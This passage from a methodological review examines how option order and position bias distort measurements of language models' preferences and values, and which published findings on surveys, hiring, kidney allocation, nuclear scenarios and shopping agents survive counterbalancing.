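| $1,000 | −3.2 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| $3,000 | −1.0 | 0.2 | −2.2 |
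| $10,000 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 0.2 |

The signs reproduce all six of GPT-4o's answers, but this model is not indifferent at $3,000. Without the order effect, it would choose the car 74% of the time. Under the same assumptions about how it values money, the six answers are compatible with any indifference point between about $1,730 and $5,480. They show that the flip lies near the crossover, as the flip condition requires, but not that GPT-4o was indifferent at the sum where it flipped.

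Averaging over both orders is good practice under either explanation, but a strong position effect still pulls the averaged shares towards 50%. Some of the rise in coherence with model size could therefore come from weaker position effects rather than clearer rankings. Mazeika and colleagues observe that order effects become rarer as models grow.

The NeurIPS version adds that order effects do not make preferences unsuitable for utility modelling, and that only high accuracy after averaging matters. That is reasonable if the aim is to recover a broad ranking of 500 very different events. It is less reassuring for a claim about two events of similar value, because such pairs contribute little to overall accuracy.

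### Preferences hidden behind a flip

Yin and colleagues start from the same behaviour at temperature 0 and test whether a preference appears when the model's answers become more random. They present each pair of options equally often in both orders and classify the pair by how often the model chooses option a.

| Type of pair | Share of a at temperature 0 | Share of a at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
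| Robust preference for a | About 100% | Above 50% |
| Fragile preference for a | About 50% | Above 50% |
| Indifference | About 50% | 50% |

Their worked example shows why sampling at a temperature above 0 helps. Option a has a utility of 5, option b has 5.1, and whichever comes first gains 0.2. At temperature 0, the model chooses a when a is first (5.2 against 5.1) and b when b is first (5.3 against 5), so it looks indifferent even though b has the higher utility.

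Now suppose that temperature 1 adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option, with every value equally likely. When a is first, it wins if the random amount is above −0.1, which has probability 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. When b is first, it wins if the amount is above −0.3, which has probability 0.7/0.8 = 87.5%. Over both orders, the model chooses b in 62.5% of cases, so its preference for b becomes visible.

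The researchers asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, all released in 2024, to choose the better wall colour for a child's room and, in a separate task, the stronger of two job candidates from their resumes. Both tasks had four levels of quality. For each level, the researchers picked colours between which the model had no consistent favourite.

At temperature 0, the models appeared indifferent in all twelve combinations of model and colour level, choosing the same position at least 98% of the time. At temperature 1, with 600 comparisons per combination, eight of the twelve showed a statistically significant preference for one colour. Five of twelve resume pairs also showed a statistically significant preference for one resume.

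The count of eight significant pairs depends on the test. The published p-values for colours match a one-sided test, but either colour could have been the favourite, and a two-sided test leaves seven. Both tests ignore position, which makes them too cautious when position bias is strong. An indifferent model should pick the first position equally often whichever colour is there, so comparing those two rates is a better test. Assuming that the position rates from the first 100 comparisons hold for all 600, a rough recalculation gives nine significant pairs, six of which remain significant after correcting for testing twelve. The finding that flips can hide preferences therefore still stands, at least for these models.

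Some of the hidden preferences are not tiny. Claude 3 Haiku chose Pale Linen over Oyster in 64% of comparisons and chose the second option in 80%. On the same assumption, it chose Pale Linen about 34% of the time when it came first and 94% when it came second. The log-odds of these rates are −0.7 and 2.7, which give a preference strength of 1.0 and a position term of −1.7. Without the order effect, the model would choose Pale Linen about 73% of the time, but at temperature 0 it picked whichever colour came second.

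The method fails when position decides the answer even at temperature 1, because each resume then wins half the comparisons. Seven resume pairs showed no significant preference. For four of them, the model had chosen the same position in 99% or 100% of the main comparisons at that quality level and temperature 1, so those results don't establish indifference. A researcher with access to the logits could still look for a preference in them, but some recent closed models provide neither logits nor a temperature setting.

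### Good options, poor options and names

The direction of the bias also makes a simple indifference strategy less plausible. The table shows how often each model picked the first colour at temperature 1, with quality falling from left to right. The researchers added Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, to check whether the position effect was limited to small models, but they did not report the test for hidden preferences on it.

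| Model | Ideal | Fair | Plain | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |

All four models favoured the first colour when both were good (primacy) and the second when both were poor (recency), but they switched at different quality levels. They showed the same pattern with resumes. GPT-4o mini always chose the first candidate at the highest quality level and never at the lowest. Yin and colleagues suggest that models compare each option with a baseline learned in training and exaggerate the difference, but they did not test this.

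If a model always used the same answer to express indifference, the direction of its order effect should not depend on the quality of the options. A defender of the indifference reading could reply that the two papers measured different things. The colour prompt had no letters and asked for the name of a colour, so its results reflect position alone. In the car example, whichever came first, the money or the car, was labelled A, so GPT-4o may have favoured the letter rather than the position. Each colour level also has only one pair per model, although the resume results cover four professions.

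Position bias can favour the middle of three options, as when GPT-4o mini always chose the middle colour at the Plain level at temperature 0. The resume task also revealed preferences unrelated to qualifications. Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 direct comparisons. All three models tended to favour female candidates, but position mattered more. GPT-4o mini chose the candidate in its favoured position in 93.6% of comparisons between candidates of the same gender and 92.8% of those between a man and a woman.

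### A difference of degree

The distinction between fragile preferences and indifference depends on the number of samples. A model computes its logits to many decimal places, so two different options will almost never have exactly equal probabilities. With enough answers, a researcher can find a statistically significant preference in nearly any pair. At the usual significance threshold and 80% power, it takes about 780 answers to detect that a model picks one option 55% of the time, about 20,000 for 51%, and about two million for 50.1%. Under the strict definition, a finding of indifference therefore mainly means that the researcher collected too few answers to detect the preference. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that fragile preferences and indifference are hard to separate close to 50%.

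The word "fragile" also covers preferences of very different sizes. By the same rough calculation as for Pale Linen, GPT-4o mini's preference for Eggshell White over Antique White has a strength of only 0.2, compared with 1.0 for Claude's. A fragile preference can even be stronger than a robust one, because the classification depends on the size of the preference relative to the bias. For example, a model's preference is fragile if Δ = 1 and δ = 1.7, but robust if Δ = 0.3 and δ = 0.1.

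It is more useful to estimate Δ with a confidence interval and decide in advance how large Δ must be to matter. For example, a researcher might treat a model as indifferent for practical purposes if the whole interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2, which corresponds to shares between 45% and 55%. If the interval includes zero but extends beyond one of those limits, the data are inconclusive.

### Tests that could separate the readings

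Each of the following tests gives the two readings a chance to make different predictions about pairs on which a model flips.

| Test | Prediction if flips express indifference | Prediction if position overrides a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a "no preference" answer | The model gives it on the pairs that flipped | The model still chooses an option on many of them |
| Rate each option separately | The options receive equal ratings | One option often receives a higher rating |
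| Improve one option slightly | The model chooses it in both orders | Flips continue until Δ exceeds δ |
| Examine pairs with a large Δ | No flips | Flips wherever δ is larger still |

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, come closest to the "no preference" test. They asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, should take priority, and allowed "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as answers. Models gave these neutral answers in 48.2% to 100% of comparisons. Forced choice therefore produces many decisions that models would not make if neutral answers were allowed.

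That doesn't establish that the models were indifferent. "Depends" can mean that the answer depends on details missing from the question, and a model may also have learned to avoid taking sides on moral questions. The researchers did not test whether the neutral answers fell on the pairs that flip under forced choice. That test would require asking about the same pairs with and without the neutral answer, reversing the options each time and varying the neutral answer's position. Even then, close pairs would probably produce both flips and neutral answers, so the test should compare pairs with similar Δ.

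Rating each option separately avoids the order of a pair, because the model sees only one option at a time. Neither Mazeika and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues report such ratings. The main difficulty is precision, since a model that gives both colours 8 out of 10 may still slightly prefer one. The scale therefore needs to be fine, or the ratings need many repeats. If a model rated one option higher across many rewordings but its choice flipped with the order in direct comparison, that would be good evidence of distortion.

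Small improvements are easy to test with money. In the constructed car example, the model flips at every sum from about $2,750 to $9,100. If each flip meant exact indifference, the model would value the car the same as both $2,800 and $9,000, yet it would choose $9,000 over $2,800 in both orders. GPT-4o's published answers cover only three sums, so we can't tell how wide the range is over which it flips.

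A wide range would be consistent with a looser strategy, in which the model answers A whenever the difference seems too small to matter. The logits could distinguish this strategy from a constant position bias. Under a constant bias, raising the sum from $3,000 to $6,000 increases the log-odds of money by the same amount in both orders, even though the model's answer changes with the order at both sums. Under the looser strategy, the model would answer A with about the same high probability at both sums, and the amount would matter only outside the range.

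The evidence points to something between indifference and a distorted preference. The hidden colour preferences show that content can still affect a model's choices on pairs where its answer changes with the order, which is hard to reconcile with a strategy that ignores small differences. However, the results for identical portfolios in Buchanan and Foster's study showed that a constant position bias does not fully explain most models' choices either. Position seems to matter more when the content gives a model less reason to choose, but it can override a preference well before that reason disappears.

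Flips at large Δ would be the clearest evidence of distortion, provided that Δ doesn't come from the flipped comparison itself. The open-weight models never flipped when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, which is consistent with both indifference and distortion. The flips between sound and flawed research proposals in *Tampered ML* are more informative, because a model that recognises the flaw has a reason to choose the sound version, so indifference is an unlikely explanation. But if the model misses the flaw in one order, the order has affected how it understands the options and not just its final choice.

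Yin and colleagues also compared colours from neighbouring quality levels, where preferences should be stronger. They report that the better colour won significantly more often, but some choices may still have flipped when the order changed. Their main pairs can't show how often position overrides a strong preference, because the researchers chose colours that were closely matched.

### Scoring a flip

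Reading an order-dependent answer as indifference or as a distorted preference affects the reported result. Suppose a model chooses between a riskier and a safer portfolio in 100 pairs, with each pair shown in both orders at temperature 0. It chooses the riskier portfolio both times in 45 pairs and the safer one both times in 25, and its choice changes with the order in the other 30.

| A flip counts as | Reported result |
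|---|---|
| A tie | Riskier portfolio preferred in 60% of pairs, with ties counted as half |
| An inconsistency | 70% consistency |
| Missing data | Riskier portfolio preferred in 64% of the remaining pairs |

The model could prefer the riskier portfolio in anywhere from 45% of pairs, if all 30 flips hid a preference for the safer one, to 75%, if they all hid a preference for the riskier one. The temperature-0 answers can't narrow this range, and none of the three scores shows it.

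If a flip shows indifference, it should count as a tie. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (2025) treats two documents as equally preferred unless the model chooses the same one in both orders. Chawla and colleagues pool the answers from both orders, which makes a complete flip a tie but keeps any remaining imbalance between the options. The tie rule is a sensible default when the differences are small, but it hides preferences like Claude's for Pale Linen.

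Treating flips as ties also changes what a transitivity test measures. The earlier model has scores of 1.4, 0.7 and 0 for x, y and z, and a position term of 1. It flips on x against y and on y against z, but chooses x over z in both orders. With flips treated as ties, x ties with y and y ties with z, but x beats z. A strict test would count this as a violation, although the underlying ranking is consistent. A test that counts only cycles of stable choices avoids this error. Such cycles can't occur under a constant position term, so finding one is evidence against a single ranking with a constant bias. However, this test ignores every pair close enough to flip.

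Counting flips as inconsistencies is a good way to measure how reliably the model will behave for someone who presents the options in only one order. A company that uses a model to choose between job candidates needs to know that the order can decide the outcome, even if the model is nearly indifferent. The same score is too harsh as a measure of whether the model has coherent preferences, because it penalises a model that has no preference but must still answer. It also gives a flip at Δ = 0.01 the same weight as one at Δ = 1.

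Treating order-dependent answers as missing data keeps mainly the stronger preferences. *Mind the Gap* shows how much this kind of selection can matter, although it dropped neutral answers rather than order-dependent ones. In that paper, Mahajan and colleagues compared each model's ranking of 16 values on abstract questions with the ranking implied by its choices in concrete dilemmas. When they allowed neutral answers to the abstract questions and excluded them, the rank correlation for Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlations for many models fell to around zero or below, because too few choices remained to produce a stable ranking.

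The increase may mean that weak preferences had added noise to the original ranking, as the researchers argue. But the higher figure describes only the comparisons where a model gave a non-neutral answer. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so if a model answers neutrally on 95% of them, only six pairs remain for ranking all the values. Mahajan and colleagues recommend explicitly modeling neutral answers in future measurements instead of discarding them.

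If logits or repeated answers at temperature 1 are available, the researcher doesn't need to classify each flip as indifference or a distorted preference. They can estimate Δ and δ for each pair, use Δ with its uncertainty in the preference analysis, and report the flip rate separately as a measure of behaviour. If only temperature-0 answers are available, it is safest to record the pair as order-dependent and report the result with flips counted as ties, along with the range between the results if every flip hid a preference for one kind of option and if every flip hid a preference for the other. In the portfolio example, the result would be 60%, with a range of 45% to 75%.

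## How much published measurements of values and choices change under these controls

Broad results, such as a ranking of texts or models, usually hold under these controls, but claims about single answers often do not. In one recent study, the direction of a change in values depended on the option order.

### Survey answers averaged over orders

Researchers often study whose opinions a model represents by giving it questions from a human survey and comparing its answers with those of different groups. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual method, which treats the probabilities of the option letters as the model's distribution of answers. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) applied this method to 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters,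 using 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey.

With the answers in their usual order, the models differed widely from one another, but each model's answers were spread about as widely on one question as on another. The spread of people's answers varies by question: they split almost evenly on their sex, but most answer no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues traced the differences between models mainly to biases such as a preference for the letter A. They then averaged each model's probabilities over all orders of the answers, or over a sample where there were too many. After this averaging, all base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, split almost evenly on every question. Instruction-tuned models varied more, but even GPT-4, the closest to the human data, was nearer to the census than to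 an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

A model can seem to share a group's opinions even when its answers don't depend on the question. Suppose such a model splits its answers evenly between yes and no, while one group answers yes 55% of the time and another 80%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of distance that is 0 for identical distributions, is 0.005 for the first group and 0.22 for the second, so the model seems to represent the first group. Santurkar and colleagues had found base models most aligned with lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic respondents. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that these groups' answers were the closest to an even split within their categories.

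An even split after averaging doesn't prove that a model has no preference. The study averaged probabilities instead of log-odds, which pulls the result towards an even split when the order effect is strong. Many of the census questions also ask for facts about the respondent, such as income, which a model doesn't have. But the objection to the alignment measure still holds, because models also appeared more aligned with groups whose answers were more evenly spread on two larger sets of opinion questions.

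The near-random answers are less likely to appear in current models. The models in Rahman and Salam's study favoured the Nordic answer even when answer positions were balanced, and Buchanan and Foster's portfolio rankings were stable after averaging over both orders.

### Cultural values on a reversed scale

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether survey measurements of models' cultural values depend on the survey's layout. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions with four-point answer scales. In one comparison, they reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "Not at all important" instead of "Very important". In another, the models answered with the full text of an option instead of its number.

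The standard deviation of the differences between countries was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two layout changes often moved the models' answers by more than that. A study that uses only one layout could therefore place a model near one country's average when the reversed scale would have placed it near another's.

Khan and colleagues measure the size of the artifact but don't report where the models would stand after averaging over both directions. They say their results don't make such surveys fundamentally invalid.

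They also tested changes other than layout by having models judge 600 pairs of cover letters, rewritten to express opposite cultural values such as individualism and collectivism. Switching between four-, five- and six-point scales changed the average ratings by 0.03 to 0.09, depending on the value. Asking the model to judge as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach changed them by 0.06 to 0.37. A hiring manager and an applicant may reasonably disagree about a letter, so the larger figures are not clear evidence of an artifact.

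Khan and colleagues also challenged the finding in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. They had GPT-4o compare every pair of 11 countries in both directions, once on a four-point scale that forced a preference and once on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. Its answers ranked the countries unequally on the four-point scale, but on the five-point scale it chose "No preference" in every comparison.

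Option order can't explain this difference, because both scales covered both directions. The neutral answers show that forced choice produced the unequal ranking, but they don't show that GPT-4o values all lives equally, since it may have learned to answer such questions neutrally. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates between lives, so they didn't directly repeat the original analysis. Still, it is no longer safe to claim that the ranking reveals a deep bias in the model that exists however one asks.

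### What later survey studies found

Later work confirms that option order can strongly affect models' survey answers. *QSTN* (2025) summarizes tests by Rupprecht and colleagues in which all nine models favoured the last option. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it was listed last as when it was listed first. Larger models were more stable.

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved models' average answers by about 0.20 on a range from 0 to 1. The researchers compared two ways of making models answer like members of particular demographic groups, and the shift did not differ systematically between them. They then reversed the scale for half of the samples, which cancels a constant bias towards later options.

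Averages over many questions can hide such shifts, because changes in opposite directions can cancel. *Stance Drift* (2026), a study of how AI distorts the messages people send through it, listed the answers from positive to negative, as most human questionnaires do. Reversing them changed its overall measure only from 0.570 to 0.584. This supports the overall result, but answers to single questions could still have shifted more.

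Option order had a more serious effect in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which trained models on different mixtures of opinion texts and measured how their agreement with statements changed. The general finding that training amplified values held under several versions of the prompt. But when the researchers reversed the order of the options and kept the labels in place, the effect of the mixture on agreement also reversed direction in most cases.

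A real change of opinion should move agreement in the same direction in both orders, so the reversal suggests that much of the measured change was in position or label bias. Comparing the trained models on their log-odds averaged over the two orders would show how much of the change was in opinion.

Sensitivity to wording also seems to depend on the type of question. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared a 40-item questionnaire about values with decisions in concrete scenarios, using five wordings of each prompt. Across wordings, questionnaire scores varied by 9.3% of their average and decision scores by 2.5%. The test did not cover option order, so decisions in scenarios may not be as resistant to order effects as they are to changes in wording.

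*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) ranked twenty models by their cultural values, using scenarios with two defensible options. The ranking held across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even where scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. But a stable ranking doesn't rule out position bias. Didenko and colleagues point out that if the answer that counts towards a score is always in the same position, a model's preference for that position adds a constant amount to its score. Such a bias would make the ranking more stable.

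### Choosing between people

Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between two candidates for outcomes such as a promotion, a university place, a loan or a layoff. In one experiment, the candidates differed in gender and in factors relevant to the decision. He then repeated the question with the genders swapped between the same profiles. In another experiment, he varied ethnicity.

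Most models chose women slightly more often than men when the outcome was favourable, and about equally often when it was unfavourable. For ethnicity, most models showed no significant difference in favourable outcomes. Pooling all models revealed an extremely small difference, which disappeared when the explicit ethnicity field was removed. Candidate order, by contrast, "markedly influenced" the choices, and most models favoured the first candidate when the outcome was favourable. *Fragile Preferences* also found that position mattered more than gender in hiring decisions.

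The order effect did not produce the gender difference. If the profiles stay in place while the genders swap, each gender comes first once, so a constant position bias helps both equally. But a strong order effect can make a demographic preference look smaller than it is. Suppose two candidates are equally qualified and being a woman adds 0.2 to the log-odds of selection. Without an order effect, the model would choose the woman 55% of the time. If being listed first also adds 2 to a candidate's log-odds, the model chooses the woman 90% of the time when she is first and 14% when she is second, an average of 52%. A selection rate near 50% can therefore come from a model with no gender bias or from one whose position bias masks its gender bias.

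*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Rozado tested 22 models across 70 professions and found that nearly all the models favored women. In his 2026 report, Rozado cites résumé research in which this preference appeared when models compared two résumés but was not apparent when they rated each one separately. Separate ratings may be too coarse to detect a slight preference, so this result doesn't show that comparing résumés created the preference.

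### Significance and size in nuclear scenarios

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) provides the best example of a position effect that is statistically clear but usually small. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and expanded them into 9,514 prompts by changing which state was acting and adding sentences that raised the stakes. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, answered every prompt five times at temperature 1. The software shuffled the options on every run and recorded each answer by its content.

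| Domain | Options | Share per position if order had no effect | Shares furthest from this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation in a crisis | 5 | 20% | 16.5% and 22.7% |
| Response to another state's nuclear program | 3 | 33.3% | 38.7% |
| Cooperation on arms control | 2 | 50% | 34.7% and 65.3% (Llama 4 Maverick) |
| Pursuit of nuclear weapons | 2 | 50% | 49.8% and 50.2% |

Most of the departures in the first three domains were statistically significant. With about 380,000 responses in total, almost any effect of order would produce this result. In 10,000 answers, for example, the standard error of a 20% share is only about 0.4 percentage points, so 22.7% would be more than six standard errors away. The test is valid even though many answers concern the same scenario, because each run drew a new order.

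Jensen and colleagues conclude that position is not a major cause for concern. Their conclusion is convincing for escalation. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Across all models, the share was 31% when North Korea was the acting state and 10% when the United States was. Every option was equally likely to appear in every position, so position bias can't explain the difference between the two states.

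Option position had a large effect on Llama's answers about arms control. With two options in random order, Llama chose the second 65.3% of the time and the first 34.7%, so moving an option from first to second place raised its probability of being chosen by about 31 percentage points on average. Randomising the order keeps this bias from favouring cooperation or refusal, but the bias still pulls the measured cooperation rate towards 50%.

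Position bias also makes the model look less consistent. Llama's five answers all agreed on 49% of arms-control prompts. A model that always took the second option on 31% of prompts and never changed its answer on the others would show almost the same split between positions as Llama, but its five answers would agree on about 71% of prompts. The rest of Llama's disagreement could come from sampling noise, or from position effects that favor the first option on some prompts and the second on others, and so cancel in the total.

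The same problem affects the benchmark's main figure for consistency. Across all models, the five answers agreed on 43% of escalation prompts. The order of the options changed each time, although Jensen and colleagues describe the runs as identical. They would need to repeat some prompts in a fixed order to separate the effect of option order from random variation.

Arms control was also the domain where models most often rejected the available answers. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control cases, compared with 12 of 64 in escalation. All 14 answers proposed conditional cooperation. Option position may have influenced arms-control answers more because neither cooperating nor refusing matched what the models would have recommended, but the sample is too small to establish this.

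### Single answers that flip within a stable result

*JEV versus LLMs* found that reversing the options changed the winner in just under 9% of comparisons but hardly affected the final scores. Jev, a decision-interface model, was judging people's survey answers, for example which of two explanations of interest rates showed more knowledge, so the result doesn't describe a chat model's own preferences.

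The flips were concentrated in pairs where Jev was unsure. Jev could also rate a pair as equal, so its chosen option sometimes had a probability below 50%.

| Probability of the chosen option | Pairs | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 5,537 | 36.6% |
| 50% to 70% | 2,984 | 11.5% |
| 70% to 85% | 2,881 | 1.4% |
| 85% to 95% | 3,862 | 0.03% |
| Above 95% | 12,103 | 0% |

The close comparisons in the top row make up a fifth of the pairs but about 84% of the flips. Reversing one of them barely changes a text's score, because the score combines at least twenty comparisons with different texts. The choices were also nearly transitive. When Jev compared 80 texts in every possible pair, only 639 of 82,160 triples formed a cycle.

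The substantive finding of one replicated study also held. In that experiment, some people read that the consequences of a US debt default were uncertain, and others read that they were certain. The first group's answers expressed more uncertainty, by 0.26 standard deviations on Jev's scale and 0.30 on GPT-4o's.

Reordering options can also change generative models' choices without overturning a study's conclusions. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney. Swapping the patients' positions changed some of the choices, but did not clearly change how much weight the models gave to attributes such as age and drinking habits, or how often they expressed indecision. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), all six models chose substantially different options when the researchers reordered the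 lists. None of the orders produced results similar to those of humans, so the study could still conclude that the models' implicit values differ from people's.

Option order affects some conclusions more than others. The kidney study supports conclusions about how much weight models give drinking habits on average, but not about which of two particular patients a model would choose. The everyday tasks show that the models differ from humans, but a claim about which option the models prefer would depend on the order in which the options were presented.

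### A ranking that did not act as an incentive

Some inconsistencies have little to do with order. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. The researchers fitted a consistent ranking for each of seven models, then asked each model to write a competition entry, which could be an essay, a grant abstract, an incident report or a translation. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt used an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking, and the other used one from the bottom third.

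Three other models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome each prompt had offered. Entries written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

The judges could detect better work. Entries won 76.8% of comparisons when the prompt urged the model to make an effort, and 61.2% when it called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled". When the prompt said the sponsor would fund something harmful, entries won 40.5% of comparisons against entries whose prompts mentioned no outcome, so the models did not ignore what the sponsor would fund.

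Order bias probably doesn't explain the null result. The judges saw every pair of entries in both orders. Any bias left in the rankings would mainly affect outcomes of similar utility, and this test compared outcomes from opposite ends of the ranking. It seems more likely that choosing an outcome and working for it are different behaviours in these models. However, the confidence interval still allows a small effect, and the incentive was only a sentence in a prompt, so a model may not have treated it as real.

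Kovač and colleagues found that the values models expressed correlated at less than 0.3 with their behaviour in a donation task, according to Didenko and colleagues. Counterbalancing can establish that a model consistently chooses one outcome over another, but establishing that this preference guides other behaviour requires observing that behaviour.

### Agents that choose from a page

An agent that shops online may be using useful information when it favours the first result, because retailers often order listings by relevance or popularity. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) presents ACES, a framework for simulating a shopping agent that opens a retailer's site, searches for a product, looks through the listings and completes the purchase.

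Whether researchers should remove the position effect depends on what they want to learn. To find out which product features an agent values, they should randomize the products' positions so that good products don't appear first more often than others. To predict what the agent will buy on an actual site, they should keep the shop's order and treat the position effect as part of the result.

Random placement also lets researchers express the position effect in money. Suppose moving a product to the top of the page adds 0.8 to its log-odds against a fixed rival, and lowering its price by a dollar adds 0.1. The top position is then worth as much as an $8 discount, which is a concern for a customer who asked for the best value. If the products were in the shop's own order, this calculation would mix the effect of position with the effect of whatever made the shop put the product there.

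Unlike a model given a short list, a shopping agent may not see every option. If it stops scrolling, it can't choose a product further down, so its choices may favour the top of the page even if it fairly compares the products it has seen. Researchers should record which listings the agent viewed and estimate the position effect separately among those listings.

### Conclusions kept and lost

| Measurement | Artifact | Size | Control or test | Conclusion |
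|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census questions, 43 models (Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues) | Order and label | Accounts for most differences between base models | Average over orders | Lost: models represent particular groups |
| Opinion questions, five models (Khan and colleagues) | Direction of the scale, type of answer | Often above 0.114, the spread between countries | Comparison of layouts | Lost: one layout shows a model's cultural position |
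| Value of lives, GPT-4o (Khan and colleagues) | Forced answer | "No preference" in 100% of comparisons when available | Neutral option, both directions | Lost: the unequal ranking holds however one asks |
| Agreement after training (*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*) | Order | Direction of change reversed in most cases | Reversed options | Lost: direction of the change |
| Choice between candidates (Rozado) | Order | Marked, while gender effects were slight | Genders swapped | Kept: slight preference for women in favourable outcomes |
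| Nuclear escalation, eight models (Jensen and colleagues) | Position | 16.5% to 22.7%, against 20% | New random order on every run | Kept: differences between models and acting states |
| Arms control, Llama 4 Maverick (Jensen and colleagues) | Position | 65.3%, against 50% | New random order on every run | Weakened: cooperation rate pulled towards 50% |
| Scaling of survey texts, Jev (*JEV versus LLMs*) | Order | 8.8% and 8.5% of winners changed | Both orders | Kept: scores correlate at 0.982 |
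| Kidney allocation (*Who Gets the Kidney?*) | Position of the patients | Some choices changed | Positions swapped | Kept: weight given to each attribute |
| Everyday tasks, six models (*Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*) | Order | Substantial in all six models | Three reorderings | Kept: results differ from those of humans |
| Rankings as incentives, seven models (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*) | None identified | 51.2% wins, against 50% | Entries judged in both orders | Lost: highly ranked outcomes motivate better work |
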